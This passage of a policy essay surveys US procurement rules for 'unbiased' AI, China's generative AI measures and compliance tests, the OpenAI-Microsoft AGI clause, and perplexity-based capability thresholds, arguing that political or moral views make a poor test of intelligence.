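OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memo from the White House budget office, repeats both principles but leaves DEI out of the second. It tells agencies to get enough information from sellers to judge whether a model complies, and suggests they may want the results of tests with pairs of politically opposed prompts. The memo doesn't apply to general standards for measuring AI, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

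The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, went further. Its new contract clause took effect on 19 October and replaces the two principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the ban on building in partisan judgements is gone, but that the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

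The Pentagon kept both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported the guidance on 23 October. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that the guidance's author called compliance with the order and the budget office's memo mandatory. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output may have broken the rules.

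The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute that opposes the order, objected at the outset that companies would have to satisfy each agency's definition of truth-seeking and neutrality. It predicted censorship and less reliable AI. The administration argues that any buyer can refuse a product that puts an agenda ahead of accuracy, and that the order leaves private customers free to buy what they like.

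China's rule applies much more widely. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have required services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The measures also ban content that encourages overthrowing the socialist system and require companies to improve the accuracy of their models' output.

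A Chinese technical standard from 2024 set out how companies should test for compliance. Each company needed a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample. A second bank held questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. The model could refuse no more than 5% of those, so a model that refused everything would fail.

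Under the American principles, developers should not build systems that take a side, although the order's only example of what to keep out is one side's ideas. Under the Chinese measures, developers must uphold specified values. Either set of rules can be good or bad policy for products, but both would give absurd results if used to define intelligence.

If upholding core socialist values were part of intelligence, Perplexity would have made DeepSeek's R1 less intelligent by retraining it to stop repeating official Chinese positions, even though R1 remained about as good at mathematics. If intelligence instead included following the American principles, the same retraining might have made R1 more intelligent. By that standard, a model could also be intelligent enough for the GSA but not for the Pentagon, or the reverse, while the two use different terms.

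The neutrality principle in Trump's order is a poor test of general intelligence, because a seller can satisfy it by disclosing the model's standing instructions or similar documents, which doesn't change what the model can do. Disclosure is sensible for buyers, who can see any ideological judgements in the documents and decide whether the slant matters.

The truth-seeking principle seems to belong more in a definition. Requiring a model to acknowledge uncertainty is close to requiring calibration, which is a real ability. But it is hard to decide which answers are true. Whether unconscious bias affects behaviour is partly an empirical question, and psychologists disagree about how much it does. A model that summarised their research fairly would be seeking the truth, but an official who had read the order's list might consider the summary ideological. Another administration could list "colour-blindness"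 or "traditional family values" instead, and its officials would have the same trouble with a fair summary of research on those.

### What depends on the definition

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording of an arrangement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in its charter's definition of AGI is too vague for a contract of this size.

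In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. A system that disagreed with everyone about politics could pass this test. In principle, a narrow system that designed a few extremely profitable drugs and could do nothing else could pass it too.

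In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Experts can notice things that a profit figure doesn't measure, but they also have their own ideas of intelligence. If some of them had expected a generally intelligent system to share their moral views, Microsoft's rights could have depended on who was on the panel.

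The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though it will no longer be exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause is dead, and The Verge concluded the same. The companies announced only the main terms, so the full contract may still define AGI. But under the published terms, declaring AGI doesn't change the licence or the payments, so Brockman's talk of "the AGI era" in September didn't affect them.

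Safety rules could make the measurement of intelligence matter again. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, the measure of error that training reduces, so lower is better. Where "the death penalty is" continues with "just" seven times in ten and "wrong" the other three, three models would score as follows:

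| Model | Probability of "just" | Probability of "wrong" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts what people write | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.84 |
| Lets its support for executions affect its predictions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| Lets its opposition to executions affect its predictions | 0.05 | 0.95 | 8.27 |

A model does best by predicting other people's opinions accurately, whatever its own may be. The supporter loses less than the opponent only because most of these texts agree with the supporter. Perplexity has other drawbacks as a measure of intelligence. Companies would have to use the same text to get comparable results, and a model gets no credit for discovering something nobody has written down. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

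A threshold that required shared beliefs would be much worse. If regulators counted a system as highly capable only when it also held ordinary moral views, a company could avoid the safeguards by training a powerful model to reject those views. The rules would then be weakest for the systems with the most worrying values.
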